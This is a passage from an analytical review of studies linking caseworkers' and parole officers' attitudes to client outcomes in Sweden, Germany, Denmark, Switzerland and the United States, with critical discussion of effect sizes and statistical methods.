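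The attitude survey followed in spring 2012. Of almost 1,900 caseworkers, 1,048 answered at least some questions, and the researchers used the 776 who answered all of them. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, sex and education but had more experience: 83% of respondents had worked at the agency for at least six years, compared with 66% of non-respondents. The 117 caseworkers who answered the questions on rules but skipped those on rehabilitation had much the same view of the rules as the 776. This suggests that excluding people who skipped questions did little to distort the results on rules, but the views of the 850 or so who did not reply are unknown.

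To measure attitudes toward rules, the researchers asked caseworkers to rate on a ten-point scale how legitimate the sickness insurance rules were, how efficient they were in getting people back to work, and how far they were "legally fixed", which presumably means clear and predictable in law. To measure attitudes toward rehabilitation, they asked caseworkers to rate on a seven-point scale how well five methods got people back to work: work testing, work training, assistive devices, paid vocational training and reassignment at the workplace. They turned each set of answers into an index from 0 to 1. The average was 0.61 for rules and 0.71 for rehabilitation. The correlation between the two was fairly low, so many caseworkers believed in both or in neither.

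The rules index combines legitimacy and effectiveness but leaves out obligation, so a caseworker who does every check purely out of duty could get a low score. If such caseworkers are common, the index will understate how much attitudes toward rules, including obligation, affect the work.

### How large the differences were

The researchers estimated the chance that a person had returned to work by a given month as

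P(returned) = α + γ₁ × rules index + γ₂ × rehabilitation index + adjustments

where the adjustments cover the local office, the claimant's diagnosis, sector, benefit history and other characteristics, and the caseworker's age, sex, education and experience. Each γ is the difference between a caseworker who scores 1 and one who scores 0 on that index. The table gives the estimates in percentage points, with standard errors (a measure of how far chance could have shifted each estimate) in brackets.

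| Time since start of sick leave | Rules index from 0 to 1 | Rehabilitation index from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | +3.0 (1.0) | 0.0 (1.1) |
| 6 months | +2.7 (0.8) | −1.9 (0.9) |
| 9 months | +2.2 (0.8) | −3.3 (0.9) |

People whose caseworkers favoured the rules returned to work sooner than others, though the gap narrowed slightly over time. Caseworkers' faith in rehabilitation made no difference in the first three months, but by nine months it was associated with fewer returns to work.

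Very few caseworkers are at either end of the scale, so the differences claimants face are usually smaller than these figures. The middle half of caseworkers scored between 0.47 and 0.77 on the rules index. Going from the bottom to the top of that range raises the chance of being back at work at three months by 0.30 × 3.0 = 0.9 percentage points, or nine people in 1,000. For rehabilitation, the middle half scored between 0.61 and 0.83, and going from the bottom to the top lowers the chance of being back at work at nine months by 0.22 × 3.3 = 0.7 points.

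Granqvist and colleagues also expressed the effects in days by comparing the highest-scoring quarter of caseworkers with the lowest. Claimants spent about 3.5 fewer days on sick leave with the caseworkers most positive about the rules than with the least positive, and about 3 more days with those most positive about rehabilitation. The average spell lasted about 120 days, so the differences are about 3% and 2.5%.

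For attitudes toward rules, the estimates in days and in percentage points agree reasonably well. A typical caseworker in the top quarter scored about 0.87 and a typical one in the bottom quarter about 0.33. That gap of 0.54 implies 1.6 points more returns at three months, 1.5 at six and 1.2 at nine. If one extra person in every 100 is off benefit for 100 days, the average falls by one day per claimant. Adding up the differences this way over the first nine months gives about 3.3 days. A difference of 3.5 days is less than a working week for one claimant, but it comes to almost 300 days of benefit over 84 such cases, the average number per caseworker in the study.

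Adding adjustments hardly changed the estimates. The three-month figure for the rules was 3.1 points with no adjustments and 3.0 with all of them. The researchers took the small effect of adjusting for recorded differences between claimants as a sign that unrecorded ones did not matter much either. This argument is persuasive about how claimants were distributed among caseworkers, but weaker about what else might distinguish caseworkers who like the rules from those who do not, because the records contained much less about caseworkers.

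### What caseworkers did differently

Caseworkers had done the first check in only 67% of spells that reached 90 days, and the second in only 67% of spells that reached 180 days. The law required both checks for everyone, but about a third were missed at each stage, which left plenty of room for caseworkers' attitudes to affect who got a check and when.

The researchers used a hazard model to see whether they did. The hazard of a check is the daily rate at which caseworkers carry it out among people still on sick leave who have not yet had one. A hazard ratio of 1.129 means this rate is 12.9% higher for a caseworker scoring 1 than for one scoring 0. In the table, an asterisk marks ratios that differ from 1 by more than chance would readily explain.

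| Step | Share of all spells | Median day | Hazard ratio, rules index | Hazard ratio, rehabilitation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sassam interview | 8% | 84 | 1.179* | 0.997 |
| Assessment meeting | 9% | 114 | 1.080 | 1.198* |
| 90-day check | 41% | 75 | 1.129* | 0.916* |
| 180-day check | 19% | 149 | 1.004 | 1.038 |

Caseworkers who favoured the rules did the 90-day check sooner, and those who favoured rehabilitation did it later and held more assessment meetings. Caseworkers who favoured the rules also used the Sassam interview more, even though its official purpose was to assess the need for rehabilitation. The interview also covers eligibility, so some caseworkers may have used it mainly to check that. Neither attitude was clearly connected with the 180-day check.

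To test whether these steps accounted for the differences in sick leave, the researchers reran the analysis but stopped following each person on the day a step took place, a method called censoring. If attitudes affect sick leave only through the checks, then until claimants are checked, they should end their sick leave at the same rate whatever their caseworker's attitudes. With censoring only at nine months, the hazard ratio for returning to work was 1.080 for the rules index and 0.940 for rehabilitation. Censoring at Sassam interviews and assessment meetings as well changed these only slightly, to 1.063 and 0.947. Adding the eligibility checks moved the ratios to 1.021 and 0.996, and neither differed clearly from 1. Granqvist and colleagues concluded that the checks explained most of the effect of attitudes.

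This method assumes that people who have just had a check would otherwise have returned to work at the same rate as similar people who have not had one. Caseworkers choose whom to check, so the assumption may be false. A caseworker who favours the rules might begin with claimants who seem nearly well, many of whom would have gone back soon anyway. Stopping follow-up at the check removes these people from the comparison and leaves the caseworker with the slower cases, so the effect of the attitude appears to shrink even if the check had no effect.

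The last estimate for the rules is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.034, which gives a plausible range of roughly 0.96 to 1.09. That range includes the original 1.080, so the effect before any check could be as large as the overall effect. The rehabilitation result has a further weakness, because the effect appeared only after three months, whereas half of the 90-day checks took place by day 75. Stopping at the checks therefore discards much of the period in which the effect was visible.

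The number of extra checks also seems too small to explain the whole difference. If 67% of people who reach day 90 have had a check, a 12.9% higher rate raises the share to about 71% (1 − 0.33^1.129), or roughly four more checks per 100 people. The same difference in attitude was associated with three more people per 100 being back at work at three months, so about two-thirds of the extra checks would have had to end an absence. Both figures are uncertain, but it seems more likely that caseworkers who favoured the rules also judged cases more strictly during the check. Censoring would hide this, because the consequences of a strict judgement come after the check. The researchers allowed for this possibility, as they expected positive caseworkers to check more often, interpret the rules more strictly, or both.

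### Earlier experiments on checks and assessments

Swedish researchers had already shown by experiment that monitoring affects how long people stay away from work. In 1988, two areas let some people, chosen by date of birth, wait until day 15 of an absence instead of day 8 before they needed a doctor's certificate. Hesselius, Johansson and Hartman (2005), in *Monitoring sickness insurance claimants*, found that absences became 6.6% longer on average, but people did not report sick more often.

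In a 2006 trial in Uppsala County, a computer randomly decided whether people on sick leave were sent a summons to a compulsory information meeting immediately or about a month later. Johansson and Lindahl (2010), in *Can sickness absence be affected by information meetings?*, estimated that the earlier summons shortened absences by about 20%. Only 30% of those called attended, so the researchers attributed a significant part of the effect to the letter, which people may have read as a sign that the agency was watching them. The trial had 275 participants, all loosely attached to the labour market, and the effect had disappeared after a year.

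The evidence closest to the attitudes study concerns the checks themselves. Sweden introduced the deadlines on 1 July 2008, but absences that had begun earlier stayed under the old rules until the end of the year. *Do Time Limits in the Sickness Insurance System Increase Return to Work?* (Hägglund, 2010) compared people who fell ill in the last week of June with those who fell ill in the first week of July, and subtracted the difference between the same two weeks of 2007. In weeks 25 to 28, around the second check, people under the new rules left sickness benefit at a 61% higher rate. Around the first check, the rate was 10% higher in weeks 5 to 8 but 11% lower in weeks 9 to 12, possibly because the healthier people had already left.

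This does not fit neatly with the attitudes study, in which caseworkers who favoured the rules were quicker with the 90-day check but not with the 180-day check. The reform had a large effect at the 180-day check and a less certain one at the 90-day check. Evidence that the 180-day check matters has since grown. Sweden relaxed it in 2021 and 2022, and Stockholm University's *Investigation proposes renewed sickness insurance* describes a government inquiry which found that sick leave then became longer and fewer people returned to work.

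Hägglund also found that people began leaving before their assessments. In autumn 2008 caseworkers did the first assessment in fewer than 20% of spells, so many people probably left because they expected an assessment that was never done. That response need not vary between caseworkers, since everyone faced the same law and few claimants can have known whether their caseworker was strict. The two studies are compatible if the deadline affected some people regardless of who handled their case, and the caseworker's attitude affected others when the assessment was done.

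The evidence on rehabilitation is harder to reconcile. In late 2007 the agency gave some people priority for an early Sassam interview, based on whether they were born on an odd or even day of the month, and made the others wait at least 45 days. Engström, Hägglund and Johansson (2012), in *Early interventions and disability insurance*, followed 13,547 people for 15 months. In February 2008, 62.8% of the priority group were still on sick leave, compared with 60.4% of the others. By the end of the study, 5.2% of the priority group received disability benefit, compared with 4.4% of the others. The researchers suggested that an assessment makes it easier for people to convey poor health to a caseworker, who cannot observe how ill they are. They reasoned that the effect should be larger for people with little to gain from returning to work, and it was larger among the unemployed.

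A second lottery in the same experiment tested early assessment meetings and showed no significant effect. Caseworkers who believed in rehabilitation held more assessment meetings, while those who favoured the rules held more of the Sassam interviews that had lengthened absences. The experiment therefore does little to explain why faith in rehabilitation went with longer sick leave. It does not rule out an effect of the meetings, because priority for a meeting raised the share of people who had one by only 4.4 percentage points. A simpler explanation is that caseworkers who believed in rehabilitation delayed the eligibility check. They may also have sent more people to programmes that kept them away from work, but the registers did not record who took part.

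### How firm the result is

The researchers surveyed attitudes in 2012, but the sick leave they studied had begun in 2010 and early 2011. They argued that attitudes would have been stable because more than 90% of the caseworkers had at least five years' service. But the deadlines had existed only since July 2008, and caseworkers had held their current positions for an average of 2.7 years. Many were still forming a view of these rules while they handled the cases. The agency also pressed staff to change. *Normeringen av handläggarna i sjukförsäkringen* (Jacobsson 2022), an ethnography of its caseworkers, describes sharp changes in goals and methods of control, which make getting employees to adjust a central concern for managers.

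The order of events matters because one of the three questions was whether the rules got people back to work, and caseworkers whose clients had recovered quickly could have answered more favourably as a result. With 84 cases per caseworker, return rates at three months would vary by about five percentage points from chance alone. A correlation of 0.12 between a caseworker's luck and their later score would be enough to produce the whole three-point estimate. The same explanation works less well for rehabilitation, since good luck should have increased caseworkers' faith in the programmes, but the clients of those with the most faith returned to work more slowly.

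In the study, "return to work" means that a sick-leave spell ended, fully or in part. Some people may have lost the benefit without having a job to go to, and a strict caseworker would produce more such cases. Other Swedish data suggest that these cases were rare among employees. In Hägglund's sample, under 1% of spells ended in registered unemployment within 28 weeks. Among people who were employed when they fell ill and later received no sickness, disability or unemployment support, Engström and colleagues found that 98% had income from work. Those people fell ill before the deadlines existed, when fewer may have left sick leave under pressure. Even a small number of such cases would matter, because the difference between ordinary caseworkers is below one percentage point. The attitudes study also did not measure people's health after they went back.

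The study gives no good reason to think that the effect differs between women and men. At six months, the estimate for the rules index was 3.0 points for women and 1.7 for men, and only the estimate for women was statistically significant, but the gap between the two is well within the margin of error. A larger effect for women would be surprising, because Hesselius and colleagues found that monitoring affected men more, and *Medical certificates and sickness absence* (2024) also lists being male among the characteristics of people who respond most.

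The difference between sectors is clearer. The estimate was 5.9 points for municipal and county council employees and 0.3 for private-sector employees, who made up almost half of the sample. Large public employers may have more alternative tasks to offer, which would give a strict caseworker more grounds for ending the benefit after day 90. Without evidence for this or another explanation, one cannot assume that the average result applies to private employees like the hypothetical warehouse worker.

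A more general doubt is that the standard errors may be too small. Each caseworker had a single score but an average of 84 cases, and those people also shared the caseworker's thoroughness, workload and manner, so their outcomes are not independent evidence about the attitude. Researchers usually correct for this by "clustering" the errors by caseworker. The article's tables contain no mention of such a correction, and the reported errors are close to what the uncorrected formula gives. The standard deviation of the rules index is 0.21. If about half of the claimants are back at three months, the formula gives 0.5 / (√65,162 × 0.21) = 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points, compared with the reported 1.0.

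The size of the correction depends on how alike the outcomes of one caseworker's clients are. Call this within-caseworker correlation ρ, and let m be the number of cases per caseworker. The standard error then grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 84 and ρ = 0.01, the factor is √1.83, or about 1.35. The t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) falls from 3.0 to 2.2. The conventional threshold for statistical significance is about 2. The article does not report ρ, so the values in the table are only illustrative. The nine-month analysis covered fewer spells, about 64 per caseworker.

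| Within-caseworker correlation | t-value, rules at 3 months | t-value, rehabilitation at 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.03 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

A correlation of 0.01 would mean that caseworkers' underlying return rates typically differ from the average by about five percentage points, and 0.03 would mean about nine. A five-point difference is plausible. Adjusting for clustering would not change the estimates but would widen their confidence intervals, perhaps enough for the interval for the rules effect to include zero. Granqvist and colleagues report that a hazard model with random effects, which can allow for unmeasured differences between groups, gave qualitatively the same results. This would answer part of the objection if the groups were caseworkers, but they do not specify what the groups were.

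Even if claimants were assigned perfectly at random and the standard errors were correct, caseworkers' attitudes were not randomly assigned. Caseworkers who favoured the rules were also keener to meet the agency's targets and more confident about the definitions of key concepts in the sick-leave process. Either difference could lead to earlier checks. A caseworker who is sure what "work ability" means may find the check easier to do and the rules easier to approve of. In that case, persuading a less confident colleague that the rules are legitimate would have little effect on when they check, but training might have a large effect.

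Granqvist and colleagues recommended making the rules more legitimate to caseworkers and giving caseworkers stronger incentives to do the checks. The second proposal has better support, because earlier researchers had compared people who faced different monitoring under otherwise similar conditions, whereas no one had changed caseworkers' views of the rules and then observed what happened to their clients.

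## Other surveys linked to case records

Researchers in several other countries have also linked officials' survey answers to case records. Most asked how officials saw their clients, how readily they used sanctions or what they thought the job was for, and few asked about rules themselves. These studies are therefore better evidence on whether officials' attitudes affect decisions at all than on whether their attitudes toward rules do.

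### Rules in German and Danish employment offices

Two studies of unemployed people did include questions about rules. For *Vermittlerstrategien und Arbeitsmarkterfolg*, Boockmann, Osiander and Stops (2014) sent a questionnaire to 536 caseworkers at ten offices of Germany's Federal Employment Agency in 2009. Only 185 finished it, 85 agreed to let the researchers link their answers to case records, and 69 had usable data. These 69 had handled 22,746 spells of unemployment. Caseworkers who described their work as more standardised were somewhat more willing to allow the link, so the sample may contain too few of those who prefer to work in their own way.

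The offices mostly assigned clients to caseworkers by occupation, though some also used surname initial or home district. The researchers therefore compared clients only with others in the same office and occupational group. They used each client's education, health, nationality and ten-year work history to estimate the probability of having a caseworker with a particular attitude. They then compared clients whose caseworkers had that attitude with clients of nearly equal probability whose caseworkers did not. This method, propensity score matching, cannot remove differences in motivation or other unrecorded characteristics. Unlike the Swedish article on sickness insurance, the German article states that its margins of error account for similarities between clients of the same caseworker.

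In one question, caseworkers reported how much weight they gave to internal instructions when choosing programmes for clients. Clients of caseworkers who gave the instructions high weight were slightly more likely to find work, but the difference was statistically significant only in the fourth month of unemployment and shrank in some checks. In another question, caseworkers placed themselves between the view that rules are indispensable to their work and the view that they need complete freedom to decide. These answers had no detectable effect on clients.

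Boockmann and colleagues point out that the agency instructed caseworkers to attempt a thorough job search before using any programme. If that explains the result, clients benefited from the content of the instruction, and caseworkers who followed a worse one just as faithfully would have slowed them down.

*Caseworker Behavior and Clients' Employability* (Weatherall and Markwardt, 2010) linked a 2006 Danish survey of 592 caseworkers to the records of 409,949 people who had been unemployed in 2005. The study gave each client the average score of the local office because it did not link clients to individual caseworkers. Its "formalism" index combines three questions: whether caseworkers enforce through formal rules or through negotiation, whether they are strict or flexible about missed appointments, and whether they follow rules to the letter or focus on results.

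Clients of more formal offices were as likely as other clients to be in work at the end of 2006, but slightly more likely to have moved to another benefit. The estimate for a one-point difference in the index is 0.069 on a logarithmic scale, which means 7% higher odds of being on another benefit rather than still unemployed (e^0.069 = 1.07). Offices seldom differed by a full point, though. A difference of one standard deviation, about 0.32 points, corresponds to about 2% higher odds.

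The lack of an effect on employment is weak evidence that formality does not matter. The index has a reliability of 0.49, so roughly half of the variation in individual scores is noise. Denmark had about 320 offices at the time, so a typical office's score is probably based on the answers of about two caseworkers. Office averages also hide differences between colleagues in the same office, which are the differences that matter when the procedure is the same for everyone.

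### Cooperation, pressure and sanctions

Swiss researchers asked how caseworkers handled the conflict between advising unemployed people and monitoring them. Some caseworkers see their main task as serving clients and meeting their wishes. Others follow their own strategy and may assign jobs or programmes without the client's consent. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2010) applied statistical matching to linked data in *Unemployed and their caseworkers*. They found that clients were more likely to be employed in the short and medium term if their caseworker placed less emphasis on a cooperative and harmonious relationship.

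In *Why Do Tougher Caseworkers Increase Employment?*, Huber, Lechner and Mellace (2017) tested whether the less accommodating caseworkers increased employment by choosing better programmes. They used mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that works through an intermediate step, here the programme a client was sent to, from the rest. The mix of programmes did not explain the increase. The researchers suggested that threats of sanctions and pressure to accept jobs might explain it. Mediation analysis has much the same weakness as the Swedish attempt to isolate the effect of eligibility checks, because caseworkers may choose programmes for reasons missing from the records.

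The German survey included a related question about whether caseworkers chose programmes mainly because the client wanted them. This is narrower than the Swiss measure, since a caseworker can ignore a client's wishes about training and still value a friendly relationship. The table gives the results for all seven attitudes and practices that Boockmann and colleagues examined. In the table, "work" means a job covered by social insurance.

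| Caseworker's answer | Share of clients | Effect on leaving unemployment | Effect on starting work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees clients often | 31% | Higher around months 4 and 5 | None clear |
| Puts quick placement first | 41% | +3.1 points at 90 days (weak) | Up to +4.6 points at ten months (weak) |
| Holds unemployed people responsible for their situation | 24% | Up to +4.7 points at two months | None clear |
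| Suspends benefit in more than emergencies | 57% | Higher at two months | Lower, but within the margin of error |
| Chooses programmes by clients' wishes | 33% | None | None |
| Gives internal instructions high weight | 62% | Slightly higher | Slightly higher, clear only in month 4 |
| Needs complete freedom to decide | 19% | None | None |

All the effects are below five percentage points, and most are statistically uncertain. Seven answers and two outcomes make 14 comparisons at each date. If none of the attitudes mattered, about 0.7 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level by chance (14 × 0.05), and the researchers looked at many dates. A few isolated significant results are therefore not much more than chance would produce. But 69 caseworkers are too few to detect small effects reliably, so the German study does not refute the Swiss one.

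In the German data, the employment gap associated with caseworkers' preference for quick placement kept growing until the tenth month, well after any placement could be called quick. The result weakened when the researchers left out spells that had begun more than six months before or after the survey. Caseworkers' priorities may have been different during those spells, so the survey may not reflect the attitudes they held then. But dropping the spells also leaves fewer cases, which makes any real effect harder to detect.

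Weatherall and Markwardt's Danish survey measured pressure with a "coercion" index, which covered whether caseworkers made decisions without the client, threatened sanctions and were sceptical of what clients told them. Across all clients, people at more coercive offices were more likely to find work and less likely to move to another benefit. When the researchers analysed insured and uninsured people separately, the estimate for employment was positive in one group and negative in the other, and neither differed clearly from zero. In both groups, people at more coercive offices were still less likely to move to another benefit.

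The same survey found that people were less likely to find work at offices where caseworkers kept a professional distance. The researchers had expected the opposite. This seems to contradict the Swiss result as well, although a caseworker may know a client's family circumstances well and still insist on a job application the client does not want to make. None of the Danish indices did much to improve predictions for individuals. With or without them, the statistical model correctly identified 86.1% of those who found work. The reported standard errors are probably too small, because the article does not mention grouping clients by office even though clients at the same office have the same scores.

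### Optimism about long-term unemployed clients

A more recent Danish study, *Knockin’ on Employment’s Door* (Nielsen and Rosholm, 2025), has a much better basis for comparing caseworkers, because the job centres divided clients among teams by age and education and assigned them to caseworkers within each team largely by turn. The study examined 10,744 meetings between 259 caseworkers and 3,598 recipients of social assistance at ten job centres from 2012 to 2016. On average, these clients had been employed for 7% of the previous five years, and a third took prescription painkillers.

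After each meeting, the caseworker recorded whether the client would have a job within a year, choosing one of five answers from "no" to "yes". The researchers treated the two most positive answers, which made up 26% of the total, as belief in the client. Clients whose caseworkers believed in them did find work more often, but this may only mean that caseworkers can tell who is employable. The researchers therefore looked at what each caseworker said about everyone else:

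optimism = caseworker's average belief in other clients − average belief among the other caseworkers in the team

Suppose a caseworker believes in 18 of 50 other clients, or 36%, while the rest of the team believe in 25% of theirs. The difference is +11 percentage points, so the caseworker counts as an optimist. A negative difference would make the caseworker a pessimist.

Optimistic and pessimistic caseworkers had similar clients. Of 33 client characteristics, including age, past employment, diagnoses and criminal record, two were related to having an optimist at the 5% significance level, and chance would produce one or two. Optimists expressed belief in their clients 19 percentage points more often than pessimists did. Using assignment to an optimist as the instrument, the researchers estimated that a caseworker's belief raised a client's chance of having a job at some time in the first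 year by 15 percentage points.

That figure applies only to the clients whose assessment depended on which caseworker they met. Being assigned an optimist instead of a pessimist changes the assessment in only about one case in five, so the average client gains about 0.19 × 15 = 2.9 points from it. The last column of the table shows the same conversion for other outcomes.

| Outcome | Average for all clients | Effect of a caseworker's belief | Effect of assignment to an optimist |
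|---|---|---|---|
| Any job in year 1 | 15% | +15 points | +2.9 points |
| Any job in year 2 | 22% | +16 points | +3.0 points |
| Any job in year 3 | 29% | +14 points | +2.7 points |
| Earnings in year 1 | $1,641 | +$2,945 | +$560 |
| Earnings in year 3 | $4,784 | +$3,484 | +$662 |
| Started education in year 1 | 4% | +7 points | +1.3 points |
| Painkillers in year 3 (daily doses) | 45 | −102 | −19 |

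Three extra people in work per 100 is a substantial difference when only 15 find work on average. It is also larger than the effect of the Swedish rules index, which would be about one point if caseworkers were split into halves in the same way. But the margin of error is wide. The first-year estimate of 15 points has a standard error of 6, so the effect of assignment could plausibly be anywhere from about half a point to five points.

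It is less certain that optimism itself produced the effect. The caseworkers gave a forecast, and one who is good at finding people jobs would be right to forecast more of them. Nielsen and Rosholm looked for signs of this among 125 caseworkers. After adjusting for each caseworker's optimism in 2013 and 2014, they found that success in placing clients in those years did not predict optimism in the next two. This suggests that a run of successes does not make caseworkers more hopeful. But someone who had always been good at the job would have been optimistic from the start, and adjusting for earlier optimism removes that part of the connection between success and optimism.

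Optimists also acted differently. A caseworker's belief raised a client's chance of starting an internship or subsidised job within a year by an estimated 35 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 39%. The researchers think belief works partly through these placements. Yet some caseworkers may send most of their clients to employers because they think placements are useful, whatever they expect of the individual. In that case the 2.9 points would still be a fair estimate of the difference between optimists and other caseworkers, but belief would not account for the full 15 points.

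The health results point to the same problem. In the third year, caseworkers' optimism reduced painkiller use by an estimated 102 daily doses and raised employment by 14 percentage points. If the whole reduction came from people finding work, each extra person in work would have had to take about 730 fewer daily doses a year (102 / 0.14), which is hardly credible. Either optimistic caseworkers improved clients' health in other ways, for example by encouraging them or getting them out of the house, or chance inflated the estimate.

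It is also unclear which clients benefited. The article reports gains in employment for clients with a vocational or higher qualification and none for the others, but the two labels may be reversed. The group labelled as qualified accounts for 71% of the meetings, while the summary statistics give 71% as the share without such a qualification.

Optimism about clients may be connected with attitudes toward rules. Schaefer and Williams (2020), in *The Impact of Probation and Parole Officers' Attitudes about Offenders*, surveyed staff and found that those who were pessimistic about offenders complied more with assessment tools. If the same holds in job centres, the Danish optimists may have been less attached to procedure than their colleagues, but the Danish study did not measure this.

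### Parole and probation officers

Parole officers supervise people released early from prison. They have a double role much like a caseworker's, enforcing the conditions of release and helping people find work, housing and treatment. Paparozzi and Gendreau (2005), in *An Intensive Supervision Program That Worked*, studied 12 officers in New Jersey who supervised 240 parolees, most at high risk of reoffending. The officers answered 24 questions on a scale from 1 (punishment) to 7 (social casework). A total of up to 71 counted as a law enforcement orientation, 72 to 120 as balanced and higher totals as social casework. Four officers fell into each group. The table shows what happened to their parolees over 12 months.

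| Outcome | Law enforcement | Balanced | Social casework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical violation (breaking a condition of release) | 42.5% | 12.7% | 5.4% |
| Parole revoked for a new conviction | 16.2% | 6.3% | 32.3% |
| Parole revoked for either reason | 58.8% | 19.0% | 37.9% |

The bottom row is almost exactly the sum of the two above it, so most revocations under the enforcement-minded officers followed a technical violation. Technical violations depend partly on how closely an officer watches and how much the officer lets pass. A high revocation rate may therefore reflect the officer's strictness as much as the parolee's behaviour.

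The low conviction rate under these officers is also misleading, because parolees already back in prison have little opportunity to commit another offence in the community. Among parolees without a technical violation, the share with a new conviction was 28% (16.2 / 57.5) under the enforcement-minded officers, 34% under the casework-minded officers and 7% under the balanced officers. On this rough calculation, the enforcement-minded and casework-minded officers had similar results, and the balanced officers still did far better than either.

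These differences are very large, but they come from only four officers per group. Each officer also worked in a different district, so the effect of the officer's orientation cannot be separated from that of the local police, courts and services. Revocation rates also differed between parole offices, at 30% in those the researchers' raters considered supportive of the programme and 50% in the less supportive ones. Paparozzi and Gendreau acknowledge that their measures were exploratory and that they could not separate these influences. *Intensive Supervision Programs*, which compared whole programmes, also found that a programme's philosophy was related to its results, and an officer's views may partly reflect that philosophy.

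A larger body of work supports the first link, from attitude to action. Steiner, Travis and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of Parole Officers' Attitudes on Supervision Practices*, found that officers with more authoritative attitudes were more likely to seek a revocation hearing when a parolee broke the conditions of parole. Attitudes did not affect how often officers imposed milder sanctions that left the parolee in the community. Attitudes may matter less for routine penalties than for the decision to send someone back to prison, which has the greatest consequences for the parolee.

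Kennealy, Skeem and colleagues (2012) interviewed about 110 parolees in Los Angeles shortly after their release and followed them for nine months. They asked whether the parole officer was fair, considered the parolee's views and deserved trust, and how tough the officer was. *Do relationships matter?*, an article from New Zealand's corrections department, cites this study and an earlier one by Skeem as evidence that perceived toughness predicts violations, revocation and rearrest. This fits the New Jersey pattern, in which enforcement-minded officers recorded most violations. But the interviews measured how parolees experienced their officers' conduct, and officers are likely to be tougher on parolees who are already likely to break parole conditions or be rearrested.

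The remaining linked surveys provide even weaker evidence about individual officials. *Selection of clients for vocational rehabilitation at six local social insurance offices* (2008) combined the records of 815 people in one Swedish county with a questionnaire to 30 officers. The office that had the fewest sick-leave periods of more than a year and often used employment training had the highest rate of return to work and the lowest rate of disability pension. Officers' attitudes differed widely. But the offices with the best and worst results also selected different kinds of clients for rehabilitation, so their results would probably have differed even if all 30 officers had shared the same attitudes.

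### Different clients and different kinds of success

Less accommodating caseworkers did better in Switzerland, optimists did better in Denmark and balanced officers did better in New Jersey. These findings seem to conflict, probably in part because the clients had different problems. In Weatherall and Markwardt's study, 77% of the people unemployed in 2005 were in work by the end of 2006. Pressure from a caseworker may lead someone in that position to accept a job offer now instead of waiting for a better one. Only 15% of Nielsen and Rosholm's clients had any job in the first year. Many were ill and had no job offers, so an introduction to an employer may have helped them more than a threat.

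The attitudes are also less opposed than they sound. A caseworker who believes that a client can work has a reason to expect more of that client, and the Danish optimists did send more people to employers. The Swiss caseworkers who did well put less weight on harmony, but they could still have thought highly of their clients' abilities. In Germany, the clearest sign of an effect on employment came from caseworkers who put quick placement first. All three results would make sense if a caseworker's focus on getting the person into a job helps, whether the caseworker is stern or encouraging. This would also explain why faith in rehabilitation went with longer sick leave in Sweden, since that index measured trust in programmes, not in the people who attended them. No study has measured all these attitudes in the same caseworkers, so this explanation is untested.

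The findings also conflict because researchers counted different things as success. In the German data, 90% of unemployment spells had ended within 360 days, but only 59% of clients had started a job covered by social insurance. The rest of those who left unemployment had entered a programme, stopped looking for work or gone somewhere else that the employment records did not show. Caseworkers who readily suspended benefits look effective at ending unemployment but not at getting people into work. Boockmann and colleagues suggest that these caseworkers' clients may have joined programmes to avoid a suspension, or withdrawn from the labour force.

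Even finding a job is an incomplete measure, because some jobs pay less than others. *Treatment versus Regime Effects of Carrots and Sticks* compares supportive measures (carrots) with restrictive ones (sticks). Where officials intended to use more of either, people spent less time unemployed, but supportive measures raised their later earnings and restrictive ones lowered them. Actually receiving either kind of measure prolonged unemployment, so the shorter spells must have come from how people behaved when they expected one.

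The agency and the client can judge the same caseworker differently. Suppose the caseworker's pressure gets the client into work a month early, in a job that pays 5% less than the one they would otherwise have found. If the better job pays 100 a month and the benefit is 60, the client receives 95 instead of 60 in the first month and is 35 better off. After that the client loses 5 a month, so the gain is gone after seven more months, and the client is then worse off for as long as the pay gap lasts. The agency has saved 60 in benefit and, if it counts only the length of unemployment, records a success.

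Researchers in a southeastern American state surveyed child welfare workers in 2015 and linked the answers of 180 of them to 571 periods that children had spent in care. Where workers were strongly committed to keeping families together, children were almost twice as likely to leave care to live with relatives (a ratio of 1.90) and about half as likely to remain in care (0.47). The analysis included only children who had the same worker throughout, and cases were not assigned to workers at random, so other differences between the children may explain some of this gap. Child welfare workers may also disagree about which outcomes count as success, and those who put the child's safety first may regard some of the early departures as mistakes. Settling this would require data on how the children fared after they left care, which the study did not measure.

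## Cases assigned by rota: how much the individual official matters

Most linked surveys cannot rule out that some caseworkers had easier clients. Some agencies divide clients by date of birth to share out work evenly, which unintentionally removes this problem, because date of birth has almost nothing to do with how soon someone would find a job anyway. If one caseworker's clients then do better than a colleague's year after year, the likely reason is the caseworker. These comparisons measure the total difference that officials make, and attitudes can account for only part of it.

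### From birthdays to comparable caseloads

In the 2000s many local offices of the Swedish employment service assigned jobseekers to caseworkers by day of birth. One caseworker might get everyone born on the 1st to the 5th of any month, and another everyone born on the 6th to the 10th. Managers liked the rule because it was transparent, evened out workloads and helped them monitor performance. The same laws and guidelines applied to all caseworkers, but each decided how often to see a client, which programmes to offer and which vacancies to suggest.

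The service kept no list of the offices that assigned clients by day of birth, so Cederlöf, Söderström and Vikström (2021), in *What makes a good caseworker?*, identified them from the records of 2.2 million spells of unemployment. In these offices, each caseworker's clients tended to be born on the same few days of the month. Even these offices made exceptions, for example for clients with special needs, which could make caseloads unequal again. The researchers therefore worked out which caseworker had the most clients born on each day of the month, and used this expected caseworker as an instrument for the one the client actually got.

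To test the method, the researchers used age, education, past unemployment and similar details to predict how long each jobseeker would be unemployed. The predicted spells were 12.5 days longer for clients of caseworkers with a university degree than for other clients, probably because offices gave harder cases to staff they thought more capable. A simple comparison of results would therefore have made the graduates look worse at their job than they were. When the researchers grouped clients by expected rather than actual caseworker, the gap shrank to half a day.

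Assignment by birthday is not perfectly random. Sweden registers immigrants who do not know their date of birth under particular days, such as the 1st or the 5th, but allowing for this hardly changed the Swedish results. Most offices of the Austrian employment service assign clients by month of birth, which other research has linked to education and wages. *How Do Caseworkers Affect Job Search Outcomes?* (Ziegler, 2025) found only small differences between Austrian jobseekers born in different months, and adjusting for them barely altered the estimated effect of caseworkers on days worked.

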